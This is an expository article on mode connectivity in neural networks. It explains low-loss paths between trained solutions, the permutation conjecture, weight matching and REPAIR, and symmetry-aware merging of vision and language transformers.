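The theorem states that a path of straight segments joins any two ε-dropout-stable solutions A and B of a ReLU network, with loss never above

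max{L(A), L(B)} + ε

The two networks can start from different weights, and their neurons do not need to be reordered first. The loss must be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

The proof combines changes to the incoming weights of idle units, which do not affect the output, with straight-line moves of the final layer's weights. When only the final layer moves, the outputs also move in a straight line, so by convexity the loss never exceeds the higher of its two endpoint values. This guarantee does not hold for earlier layers, because activation functions come between them and the output. Every step that affects the loss therefore changes only the final layer's weights.

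For a network with two hidden layers, the first stage switches off half of each hidden layer in six segments:

1. In the final layer, multiply the weights from the half of the second hidden layer that will stay by r, and reduce the weights from the other half to zero.
2. The other half is now idle. Turn it into a copy of the first half, but one that reads only from the units of the first hidden layer that will stay.
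3. Shift the final layer's weights from the original half to the copy.
4. The original half is now idle. Make it identical to the copy.
5. Shift the final layer's weights back. The output does not change, because the two halves are identical.
6. Set the weights of the idle units, now half of each hidden layer, to zero.

Dropout stability limits the loss at the ends of steps 1 and 3, and convexity limits it in between. For a deeper network, the construction repeats the middle steps for each earlier layer, so the number of segments grows in proportion to depth.

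The same procedure thins network B, and eight more segments join the two thinned networks. The path first writes the thinned B into the empty half of A, so that the two run side by side and meet only at the final layer. Shifting the final layer's weights from A to B then gives the output

(1 − t)f_A(x) + t f_B(x), with t running from 0 to 1

A third segment clears A's old units, and five more put B's units in their original places. Following B's thinning path in reverse then restores B in full. With two hidden layers, the whole path has 6 + 8 + 6 = 20 segments.

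In the middle of this path, the network is an ensemble of two half-size networks. The loss stays low along the path as the outputs change from A's to B's. This construction shows that a path exists, but it doesn't explain why the curves found in 2018 could be so simple, with only one bend.

### Noise stability and shorter paths

Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a path of ten segments, whatever the depth, from a stronger condition called noise stability. It combines four quantities measured on the training data:

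- the layer cushion μᵢ, the size of layer i's output relative to an upper limit set by the sizes of its weights and input
- the interlayer cushion, a similar ratio across several layers, whose smallest value from layer i onwards is μᵢ→
- the activation contraction c, the largest factor by which ReLU shrinks a layer's signal
- the interlayer smoothness ρ, which measures how nearly the layers act as a linear map when units drop out at random

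For a network with d layers, the definition requires ρ to be at least 3d and the signal in each layer to be spread over many units. The network is then ε-noise stable with

ε = β c d^(3/2) max‖f(x)‖ / (√h_min · min μᵢμᵢ→)

where β limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and h_min is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. If the other quantities stay the same, making every layer four times as wide halves ε.

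The theorem also requires that no unit's outgoing weights dominate a layer. Under these conditions, switching off random units barely changes the signal in any layer. A single straight segment can then replace the thinning procedure at each end, so the path has ten segments, with eight between the two thinning segments. Loss along the path exceeds the higher of the two endpoint losses by at most about ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. A variant with 13 segments passes through a third, much narrower network that also has low loss. This lowers the bound because the path only has to free enough units to hold the narrow network.

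### How much spare capacity trained networks have

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested these conditions on convolutional networks, treating each filter as a unit. Networks with three layers of 32 filters, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST without dropout, were fairly dropout stable when judged by the best of 20 random selections of filters. For CIFAR-10, they trained VGG-11 networks with dropout. Training loss stayed fairly low on the 13-segment path between two of these networks, but it reached 2.34 on the straight line between them, where accuracy fell to 10%. Networks trained without dropout had similar stability measurements except in the first few layers.

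Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that SGD itself produces dropout-stable solutions when the layers are wide enough. Their simplest network averages the contributions of N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

In this setting the trained units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so a subset gives nearly the same average as the whole layer. Keeping only M of the layer's N units changes the loss by at most order √(log M / M), however large N is. Two SGD solutions can be joined by a path of seven line segments, along which the loss rises by at most order √(log N / N). Both bounds also include a term that vanishes as the training step size shrinks.

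For networks with at least four layers, the rise is of order √((d + log N)/N), where d is the largest of the network's input, output and internal feature dimensions. The width N must therefore be much larger than d for the rise to be small. The proof assumes squared error and training that uses each example only once. For these deeper networks, it also assumes that the first and last layers stay at their random starting values. The bounds contain constants that can grow very quickly with training time, so they show how the rise shrinks with width but are not useful for estimating its size in a particular network.

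Experiments under more ordinary conditions show how much width this takes. Shevchenko and Mondelli trained every layer with cross-entropy and then removed half the units. With 3,200 units per layer, the removal raised error from under 2% to about 3% on MNIST, and from under 14% to under 16% on CIFAR-10 using image features from a pretrained network. Even with 12,800 units per layer, it raised the error of a four-layer CIFAR-10 network by 3.6 percentage points.

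Dropout stability often fails in narrower networks and on harder tasks. In *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) report that it failed on CIFAR-10 and at moderate widths, and that the path built by Kuditipudi and colleagues then had high loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove a theorem with a weaker condition. They choose at least half the units in a layer and train a new, small subnetwork from those units to the output, instead of only rescaling existing weights. The highest loss on the path is then at most the largest of the losses at its two ends and the losses of these subnetworks. This method produced low-loss paths between SGD solutions for which the earlier construction had failed.

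The width their theorem requires depends on how useful the features in each layer are. With N training examples and some mild conditions on the features, widths of order √N in the last two hidden layers are enough. For ReLU networks with ten outputs and 50,000 examples, their inequality gives about 2,900 units in each of those layers. If half the units in each layer already separate the classes linearly, the network needs almost no extra width. The theorem covers only pairs of solutions that meet these conditions, which researchers can check on a trained network.

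### Very wide networks

Other proofs cover every pair of points in weight space, whether or not training would reach them. These proofs concern sublevel sets. The sublevel set for a value α contains all weights with loss at most α. If every sublevel set is connected, a path joins any two points without the loss exceeding the higher of their losses.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved this for networks whose first hidden layer has at least 2N units, where N is the number of training examples. The 2021 note reduced the requirement to N + 1. Both results assume that later layers become narrower towards the output and that the activation function is strictly increasing and unbounded in both directions. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, meets the activation condition, but ReLU does not. For ReLU, the 2019 result requires at least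 2N units in every hidden layer.

The proof for N + 1 units relies on an idle unit, like the third unit in the swapping example. A unit's responses to the N training examples form a list of N numbers. Among N + 1 such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so the other units can supply that unit's contribution, leaving it idle. Along the path, the idle unit's incoming weights then change to match those of a unit in the target network. Repeating this makes the two networks' first layers identical, and a separate argument connects the remaining layers.

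For CIFAR-10, N + 1 is 50,001. The ReLU version needs 100,000 units in every hidden layer, so a single weight matrix between two of these layers would have ten billion entries. The entire reduced VGG-16 that Frankle and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 14.7 million weights. Large language models are even further from meeting the condition, because they train on far more examples than any layer has units. Nguyen also notes that the results do not apply directly to convolutional networks.

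Connected sublevel sets do not guarantee that training succeeds. As Sun and colleagues explain, a very wide network can still have local minima with a higher loss than the global minimum. Each of them has a path to lower loss that never goes up, but the path may start with a flat stretch where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

### A wide network with separate solutions

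Having more units than the task needs does not guarantee connected solutions. For any width h, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset that two hidden ReLU units can fit exactly, but for which the solutions of a network with h hidden units are disconnected. Each input has h + 2 features, each target is 0 or 1, and two different formulas give the correct answer on every example:

target = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

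target = ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄) + … + ReLU(xₕ₊₂)

A network that uses the first formula has two active units, one with a negative output weight. A network that uses the second formula needs all h units, each with a positive output weight. On a path from the second network to the first, some output weight has to reach zero before any can become negative. At that point, at most h − 1 units with positive output weights would have to fit the data.

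The dataset makes this impossible. Some examples with target 0 have one feature equal to −1 and all others equal to 0. Units with positive output weights cannot cancel each other, so none can respond to these examples, which rules out negative incoming weights. In the examples with target 1, x₁ and x₂ keep growing while the target stays the same, so no unit can use them. That leaves the other h features, exactly one of which equals 1 in each of these examples. With fewer than h units, at least one unit has to combine two of these features. The features that are not 1 equal −1 in some examples and 0 in others, so that unit's response varies even though the target is always 1.

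The example is consistent with the theorem on dropout stability, because a network that needs all its units is not dropout stable at ε = 0. It is also weaker than it may appear, because the dataset changes with h. If the data stay fixed and the network gains two more hidden units, a zero-loss path joins the two solutions. The new units can learn to compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) while their output weights are zero, and the network can then shift its output weights from the old units to the new ones. The construction also does not show that SGD would find the solution that uses all h units.

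### Results from 2024 to 2026

Many of the paths above rely on directions in which weights can grow or shrink freely. Weight decay, which most training recipes include, removes some of this freedom. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², a small penalty on a² + b² reduces the two curves of solutions to two points, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) analyses this case for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the layer widens, the set of best solutions changes from isolated points to continuous pieces and finally to one connected set, a sequence the paper calls the "staircase of connectivity". An algorithm can use the data to compute the exact widths at which these changes occur.

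Zhang and colleagues extended this theory to penalties that correspond to different optimisers. They proved that 4P hidden units are enough to connect the best solutions under a given penalty, where P is the number of on–off patterns a ReLU unit can produce across the N training examples. With two input features and no offsets, P is about 2N, so about 8N units are enough. With three features, P is of order N². The true threshold may be much lower, but the proof does not guarantee that solutions are connected in networks of ordinary size.

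Training also cannot always follow a path that exists. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and output weight a, gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no weight decay keeps ‖w‖² − a² constant. If this quantity is negative, a can never reach zero and so cannot change sign. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) shows that, in networks with one output, the weights that share the same values of these quantities can form separate regions. In an experiment in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026), small networks were trained to add two numbers between 0 and 1, which requires at least one positive output weight. Networks that started in the region where all output weights are negative could not reduce the training loss below a certain level.

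The number of separate pieces also depends on the architecture. Zhao and colleagues found two pieces for two equal-width layers without activation functions, and with l such layers there are 2^(l−1). Three layers of one unit each therefore give four pieces, and a shortcut connection around the first two layers reduces the number to three. If the layers have at least two units, reordering the units of one solution can put it in the same piece as any other solution.

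## Straight low-loss lines in image classifiers

The straight line between two separately trained image classifiers usually crosses a barrier of high loss, even when a low-loss curve joins them. The barrier can disappear if the two networks share the early part of their training, or if researchers reorder the hidden units of one network to match the other. When the loss stays low along the whole line, researchers can combine the networks with little computation by averaging their weights, which gives the line's midpoint.

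### Networks that share a start

Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how early in training the outcome is settled. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training both, each with its own random order of examples and its own random changes to the images.
3. Measure how far the error rises along the straight line between the two finished networks.

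The barrier is high between copies that share only their starting weights (k = 0), and it shrinks as k grows. The table shows when the rise in test error fell below the 2% cutoff. LeNet is a small digit classifier, ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception-v3 is another convolutional network.

| Network | Data | Copies connected from | Share of training |
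|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When the two ImageNet networks are measured by training error, ResNet-50 reaches the cutoff later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried.

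A larger k also leaves the copies less time to move apart, which alone could explain the smaller barrier. Frankle and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by restarting the learning-rate schedule at the split and training both copies for a full-length run. The barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the state of the network at the split rather than on the training time left after it.

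The low-loss region around such copies has many dimensions. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, split many copies off from one training run. If the split came late enough, the network at the centre of the region they spanned performed better than the copies. Even about 300 copies of LeNet spread out in as many independent directions as their number allows.

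### Averaging fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on a narrower task or dataset. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network resemble copies split off at a very large k, because they share all of pretraining and differ only in a short final stage. The straight lines between them therefore often have low loss, and the average of their weights is a working network.

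The averaged network can even perform better than the networks it combines. Li, Peng and colleagues explain in *Deep Model Fusion* (2023) that training tends to stop near the edge of a wide low-loss region, and that averaging several solutions gives a point closer to the middle. Unlike an ensemble, the averaged network takes no more computation to run than a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues credit Mitchell Wortsman's group with reaching state-of-the-art accuracy on ImageNet in 2022 by averaging many fine-tuned models, a method known as model soups. They also cite a 2022 study by Jeevesh Juneja and others in which some models fine-tuned for the same task had a loss barrier between them, so a shared starting point does not guarantee a low-loss line between two models.

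### The permutation conjecture

Networks that begin from different random weights have no shared start. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the main obstacle between them is the arbitrary order of their hidden units. In the formal version that Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, give, sufficiently wide networks have a set S of solutions and a rule Q that assigns a reordering to each solution, such that

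B(Q(θ₁)[θ₁], θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S

Here B is the barrier on the straight line, and Q(θ₁)[θ₁] is the first network with its units reordered. SGD finds a solution in S with high probability. If the conjecture holds, the solutions SGD finds in wide networks all lie in copies of a single low-loss basin, one for each order of the units.

The first evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues found that the barriers between separately trained networks looked like the barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same pattern would appear if many unrelated basins had barriers between all of them. The direct evidence was limited to a digit classifier with one hidden layer and came from a days-long trial-and-error search for good reorderings.

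### Matching the units of two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced this search with a much faster method called weight matching, which pairs units that have similar weights. A small example shows how it works. Two networks with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output both approximate ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂):

| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
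| A, unit 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| B, unit 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.1 |
| B, unit 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.1 |

For the input (1, 0), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0.88. For (0, 1), they output −1 and −0.88. A network with the plain average of their weights outputs −0.005 for the first input and 0.005 for the second, so it has lost the function almost completely.

To score a pair of units, weight matching multiplies their corresponding weights and adds up the products. Unit 1 of A and unit 1 of B score

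1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 + 1 × (−1.1) = −1

The four scores, with A's units as rows and B's as columns, are

| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A, unit 2 | 2 | −1 |

The method pairs each unit of A with exactly one unit of B. Keeping B's order gives a total score of −2, and swapping its units gives 4, so the method swaps them. The average then has incoming weights (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) and outgoing weights 1.05 and −1.05. It outputs 0.945 and −0.945, which lie between the outputs of A and B. The pairing with the highest total score also gives the smallest distance between the two sets of weights. Here the swap reduces the squared distance from 12.06 to 0.06.

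Finding the pairing with the highest total is a linear assignment problem. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. Several hidden layers make the problem much harder, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, and the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They therefore take the layers one at a time, in random order, and hold the others fixed. The scores for layer ℓ are the entries of

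W_ℓᴬ P_ℓ₋₁ (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_ℓ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ P_ℓ₊₁ W_ℓ₊₁ᴮ

where the P matrices are the current reorderings of the neighbouring layers. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm repeats this until no layer changes. It took 33 seconds for a pair of ResNet-50 networks.

Activation matching instead pairs units by their responses to training examples. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), unit 1 of A responds with (1, 0), and the two units of B respond with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). Unit 1 of A therefore matches unit 2 of B, which gives the same swap. This method needs data, but it can match each layer separately. A third method uses gradient descent to look for the reordering that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint. It produced slightly better lines than the other two but needed far more computation.

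In large networks, weight matching brings the weights together much less than in the example. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, attribute its success to reordering that aligns the leading singular vectors of the two networks' weight matrices. These are the directions in which a layer amplifies its input most, and they largely determine what the layer does.

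### Where matching works and fails

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, weight matching produced the first straight line without a barrier between separately trained ResNets, which were very wide versions of ResNet-20. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that removing the barrier requires 32 times the standard width for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16. At standard width, a clear barrier remained for both. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

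Ainsworth and colleagues list other failures:

- networks in the early stages of training
- VGG networks trained on MNIST
- fully connected MNIST networks trained with too low a learning rate for SGD or too high a rate for Adam
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with few possible reorderings

Failing to find a reordering that gives a low-loss line does not disprove the conjecture, because there are far too many reorderings to check. In a tiny network, though, all of them can be checked. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two solutions by hand for a network with two hidden layers of two units, which has to recognise points with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One solution checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. None of the four reorderings gives a low-loss line. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find,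 but it shows that any explanation has to involve the training process as well as the architecture.

### Variance collapse and its repair

Averaging causes part of the remaining barrier. Jordan and colleagues found that the signals inside an averaged network vary less across inputs with each successive layer. In an averaged 35-layer fully connected network, the last layers respond almost identically to every input, so the network can no longer distinguish between inputs.

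A short calculation shows how this variance collapse begins. Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs to the activation function at two matched units in the first hidden layer, with equal variance and correlation ρ. The averaged unit receives (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose variance is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X₁)

If the two units were identical, ρ would be 1 and the variance would not change. In practice, matched units have a correlation of about 0.4, so the variance falls by 30%. If every layer lost the same share, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but Jordan and colleagues measured a more than tenfold drop by the final layers of VGG and ResNet-50.

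Their correction, REPAIR, restores the mean and standard deviation of each unit without any gradient descent:

1. Measure the mean and standard deviation of each unit in both trained networks.
2. Add batch normalisation layers to the averaged network, and set their target values to the average of the two measurements.
3. Pass about 5,000 training examples through the network, so that the new layers can collect their own statistics.
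4. Fold the resulting scales and shifts into the existing weights, which returns the network to its original design.

The table gives test accuracy at the midpoint between two reordered networks, before and after the correction. For ImageNet, it is accuracy on the validation images.

| Network and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
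| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18 networks were 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, so variance collapse caused almost all of the barrier there. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20 percentage points remained for ResNet-50 and 13 points for the double-width version. Harder datasets may need even wider networks.

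The results for layer normalisation also explain an apparent contradiction. Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi had matched standard ResNet-18 networks with a more flexible method, yet accuracy on the line between them still fell to 77%. Ainsworth and colleagues reported no barrier for wide ResNets, but they had replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the signal for each input, which probably stops the losses of variance from building up. Batch normalisation does not correct these losses because it uses stored averages after training.

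A repaired network no longer lies exactly on the straight line, because the correction rescales its weights. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their results support only a looser form of the conjecture. At practical widths and with batch normalisation, some correction of this kind appears necessary.

Reordering and repair can also combine networks trained on different data. Jordan and colleagues divided the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves and trained a classifier on each. One half had 80% of the images from the first 50 classes and 20% of those from the other 50, and the second half had the reverse. The best repaired network on the line between the two classifiers had a test loss of 1.30 on all 100 classes, well below the loss of either one. Ainsworth and colleagues had reached 1.73 in the same experiment without repair, though part of the difference comes from their networks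 being weaker.

### One reordering for many networks

Reordering networks B and C so that each has no barrier with A doesn't guarantee that B and C have no barrier with each other. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) distinguish two claims that earlier work had not clearly separated. Weak connectivity means that every pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier, possibly a different one for each pair. Strong connectivity means that each network has a single reordering that removes its barriers with all the others at once. Averaging three or more networks requires the strong form. The formal conjecture also implies the strong form, on the natural assumption that a reordered solution counts as a solution, but earlier experiments had tested only the weak form.

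Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks with a third and measured the barrier between the two. The barrier was lower than before the alignment and fell further in wider networks. They took this as the first sign that strong connectivity may hold in wide enough networks.

They also found that a reordering computed from two trained networks removes most of the barrier between earlier snapshots from the same two training runs. Reorderings computed at the start of training did not help later. Weight matching relies on large weights, which develop late in training. This may explain why Ainsworth and colleagues found no low-loss lines between networks early in training. A reordering that gave a low-loss line may already have existed, but weight matching could not yet find it.

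Results for merging more than two networks are mixed. Ainsworth and colleagues had merged up to 32. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, showed that methods designed for pairs can fail to bring several networks into one basin. When they extended the gradient-based search to several networks at once, the merged network had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs were small. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, instead maps the units of every network to a common ordering that belongs to none of them. Mapping from network A to B to C and back to A then returns every unit to its original place, which separate pairwise matchings do not ensure.

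### Wide networks without reordering

The usual explanation for the role of width was that wider layers can be reordered in more ways. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. In the paper, Akira Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of very wide, separately trained networks without reordering them. The table gives the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over three pairs.

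| Network and data | No reordering | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times the width, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, 16 times the width, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, 16 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The values varied too much between pairs to show that matching does harm, but the barriers were small without it. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did not reduce accuracy.

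The explanation is that the averaged network acts as an ensemble of the two originals. Suppose the first hidden layer of the average produces ½(z_a + z_b), where z_a and z_b are the responses of the two networks. The next layer's averaged weights turn this into

¼(W_a z_a + W_b z_b + W_a z_b + W_b z_a)

In very wide networks, each weight matrix responds to relatively few directions, and the other network's signals lie mostly outside those directions. The last two terms are then close to zero, which leaves a quarter of the sum of the two networks' own signals. If the activation function acts almost additively on these signals, the same approximation holds in every layer, and a network with L layers outputs about 2⁻ᴸ times the sum of the original outputs.

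Shrinking all the outputs by the same factor does not change which class scores highest, but it makes the classifier less confident, which raises the loss. The study corrected this by multiplying the outputs by one constant, fitted on 20% of the test images, and measured the loss on the rest. Without this calibration, the loss barrier remained even in the widest networks. Removing the barrier also depended on weight decay, which keeps the number of active directions small. With weaker weight decay, the barrier returned.

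The conjecture concerns only sufficiently wide networks, so a barrier at ordinary width does not refute it. But at widths where the barrier does vanish, reordering may not be the reason. Two networks can share a low-loss line without having learned matching units, so the successes of 2022 do not by themselves show that the units matched.

Reordering still has a role in theory. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan et al., 2025) shows that the barrier after reordering eventually falls in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves it. Researchers also still use weight matching. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), for example, describes a system that generates the weights of new networks. The system first matches all its training networks to one reference so that they share a common order.

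As of 2026, the conjecture is well supported for pairs of wide networks on small image datasets but unproven in general. Zhang and colleagues summarise the field's view that loss typically rises along straight lines between raw weights but often stays low once symmetries are taken into account. Those symmetries now include more than the order of the units. Ainsworth and colleagues had already suspected that reordering is necessary but not sufficient, because narrow networks train much like wide ones but still have loss barriers between them after reordering. They suggested that units in one network may correspond to weighted combinations of units in the other, which no reordering can match.

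## Straight low-loss lines between large transformers

Reordering hidden units removes the barrier between some wide image classifiers but leaves a clear one between transformers. In parts of a transformer, replacing units with the weighted combinations that Ainsworth and colleagues had in mind also leaves the network's function unchanged. Methods that use these combinations have cut the barrier between some pairs of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights to about a twentieth of its original height.

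### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list, so the same list, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network. Within each layer, attention passes information between tokens through several parallel heads, and then a feed-forward network with one hidden layer processes each token separately. A vision transformer (ViT) does the same with patches of an image.

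If the rows of X are the tokens, one attention head computes

softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_h) X W_V W_O

The product inside the brackets scores every pair of tokens by comparing a query, XW_Q, with a key, XW_K. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, the head mixes the values XW_V in those proportions, and W_O writes the result to the residual stream. The head size d_h is the number of coordinates in each query and key.

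The largest symmetry comes from normalisation, which rescales each token's list x before a layer reads it. The simplest form, RMSNorm, divides x by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation does not change the length of a list, so for any orthogonal matrix G (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection)

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G

The whole residual stream can therefore rotate by G without changing the output. Every matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes GᵀW_in, which undoes the rotation, and every matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes W_outG. All layers must use the same G because they share the stream. With 768 entries per token, G has 294,528 degrees of freedom.

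Most models also multiply each normalised entry by a learned weight, which ties the stream to particular coordinates and would break the symmetry. Multiplying these weights into the next matrix avoids this without changing the output. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but it reduces to RMSNorm once this subtraction is built into the matrices whose outputs are added to the stream.

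Attention has two further symmetries. The outputs of the heads add up, so their order is arbitrary. Within a head, only the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O affect the output, and for any invertible matrices M and N the changes

W_Q → W_QM, W_K → W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ

W_V → W_VN, W_O → N⁻¹W_O

leave both products as they were.

In the feed-forward part, the hidden units can change order as in any other network. Many recent language models use a gated version,

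(φ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Here one can also multiply any column of W_up by a nonzero number and divide the matching row of W_down by the same number.

### What rotary position encoding removes

The formula for a head takes no account of word order. Some transformers correct this by adding a position signal to the input, which leaves the symmetries of attention intact. Many current language models instead use rotary position encoding, which inserts a matrix R between query and key. The score for tokens at positions m and n becomes

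x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

R_{m−n} splits the head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance m − n, at a different rate for each pair. After the change of W_Q and W_K above, the middle of the formula contains MR_{m−n}M⁻¹. This equals R_{m−n} at every distance only if M commutes with all these rotations.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (*Functional Equivalence in Attention*, 2026) proved that, for almost all weights, the matrices M that are still allowed consist of one 2 × 2 block per pair of coordinates, with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). Each block can only rotate and scale its own pair. For a head with 64 coordinates, M then has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. R does not restrict the matrix N because it does not come between the values and the output.

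### Learned matching

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extended weight matching to several of these symmetries. The method uses a direct formula to find the rotation that brings the residual-stream weights of two networks closest together. It pairs the heads by comparing the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which do not depend on M or N. It then pairs the feed-forward units as in other networks, and repeats the steps.

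Weight matching brings the weights closer together but never measures the loss between the two networks. Learned matching starts from its result and lowers that loss directly:

1. Keep network A as it is, and transform network B with the current rotation and reorderings.
2. Average the two networks, giving A a random share between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Measure the loss of the average on a batch of training examples.
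4. Use the gradient to adjust the rotation and the reorderings, and repeat.

This process changes B's weights but not its function. Theus and colleagues tested the method on small six-layer models trained from different random starts. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
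| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reorderings only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the residual stream could rotate or just reorder its entries, so the rotation accounts for the improvement. Theus and colleagues compared the transformations before and after learning and found that learning hardly changed the reorderings and adjusted the rotation by angles mostly below 45 degrees. The ViTs reached a zero barrier within one or two epochs when learning started from weight matching, but still had a barrier after 15 epochs when it started from scratch.

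Rotation can also be used to compare networks of different widths. A rectangular version of G turns a ViT with 256 entries per patch into one with 512 that computes the same function. Loss still rose noticeably along the line from this widened network to a ViT trained at the larger width, close to the widened network.

### Dual learned matching

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, made two main changes. They added the invertible changes inside the heads, and they transformed both networks instead of one. Their procedure, dual learned matching, runs as follows:

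1. Apply weight matching, build the result into the weights, and keep the order of heads and feed-forward units fixed from then on.
2. Give each network its own rotation, scaling and invertible matrices, all initially set to make no change.
3. Transform both networks, draw a random λ between 0 and 1, and form the average λA′ + (1 − λ)B′ of the transformed networks.
4. Measure the loss of this average on a batch of examples, adjust both sets of transformations by gradient descent, and return to step 3.

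An ordinary gradient step on G would not keep it orthogonal. Li and Shen therefore compute it from a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S, using the Cayley transform

G = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹

Every such S gives a valid rotation, so training can adjust its entries freely. In two dimensions, S has a single free entry s and gives a rotation by 2 arctan(s). A similar construction keeps M and N invertible.

Li and Shen applied the method to pairs of publicly released models. The table shows the barriers on ImageNet for ViTs, and on text from Wikipedia articles (WikiText) for Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. "Learned" is the method of Theus and colleagues, and "one-sided" is the version of the new method that transforms only one network.

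| Models | Raw | Weight matching | Learned | One-sided | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

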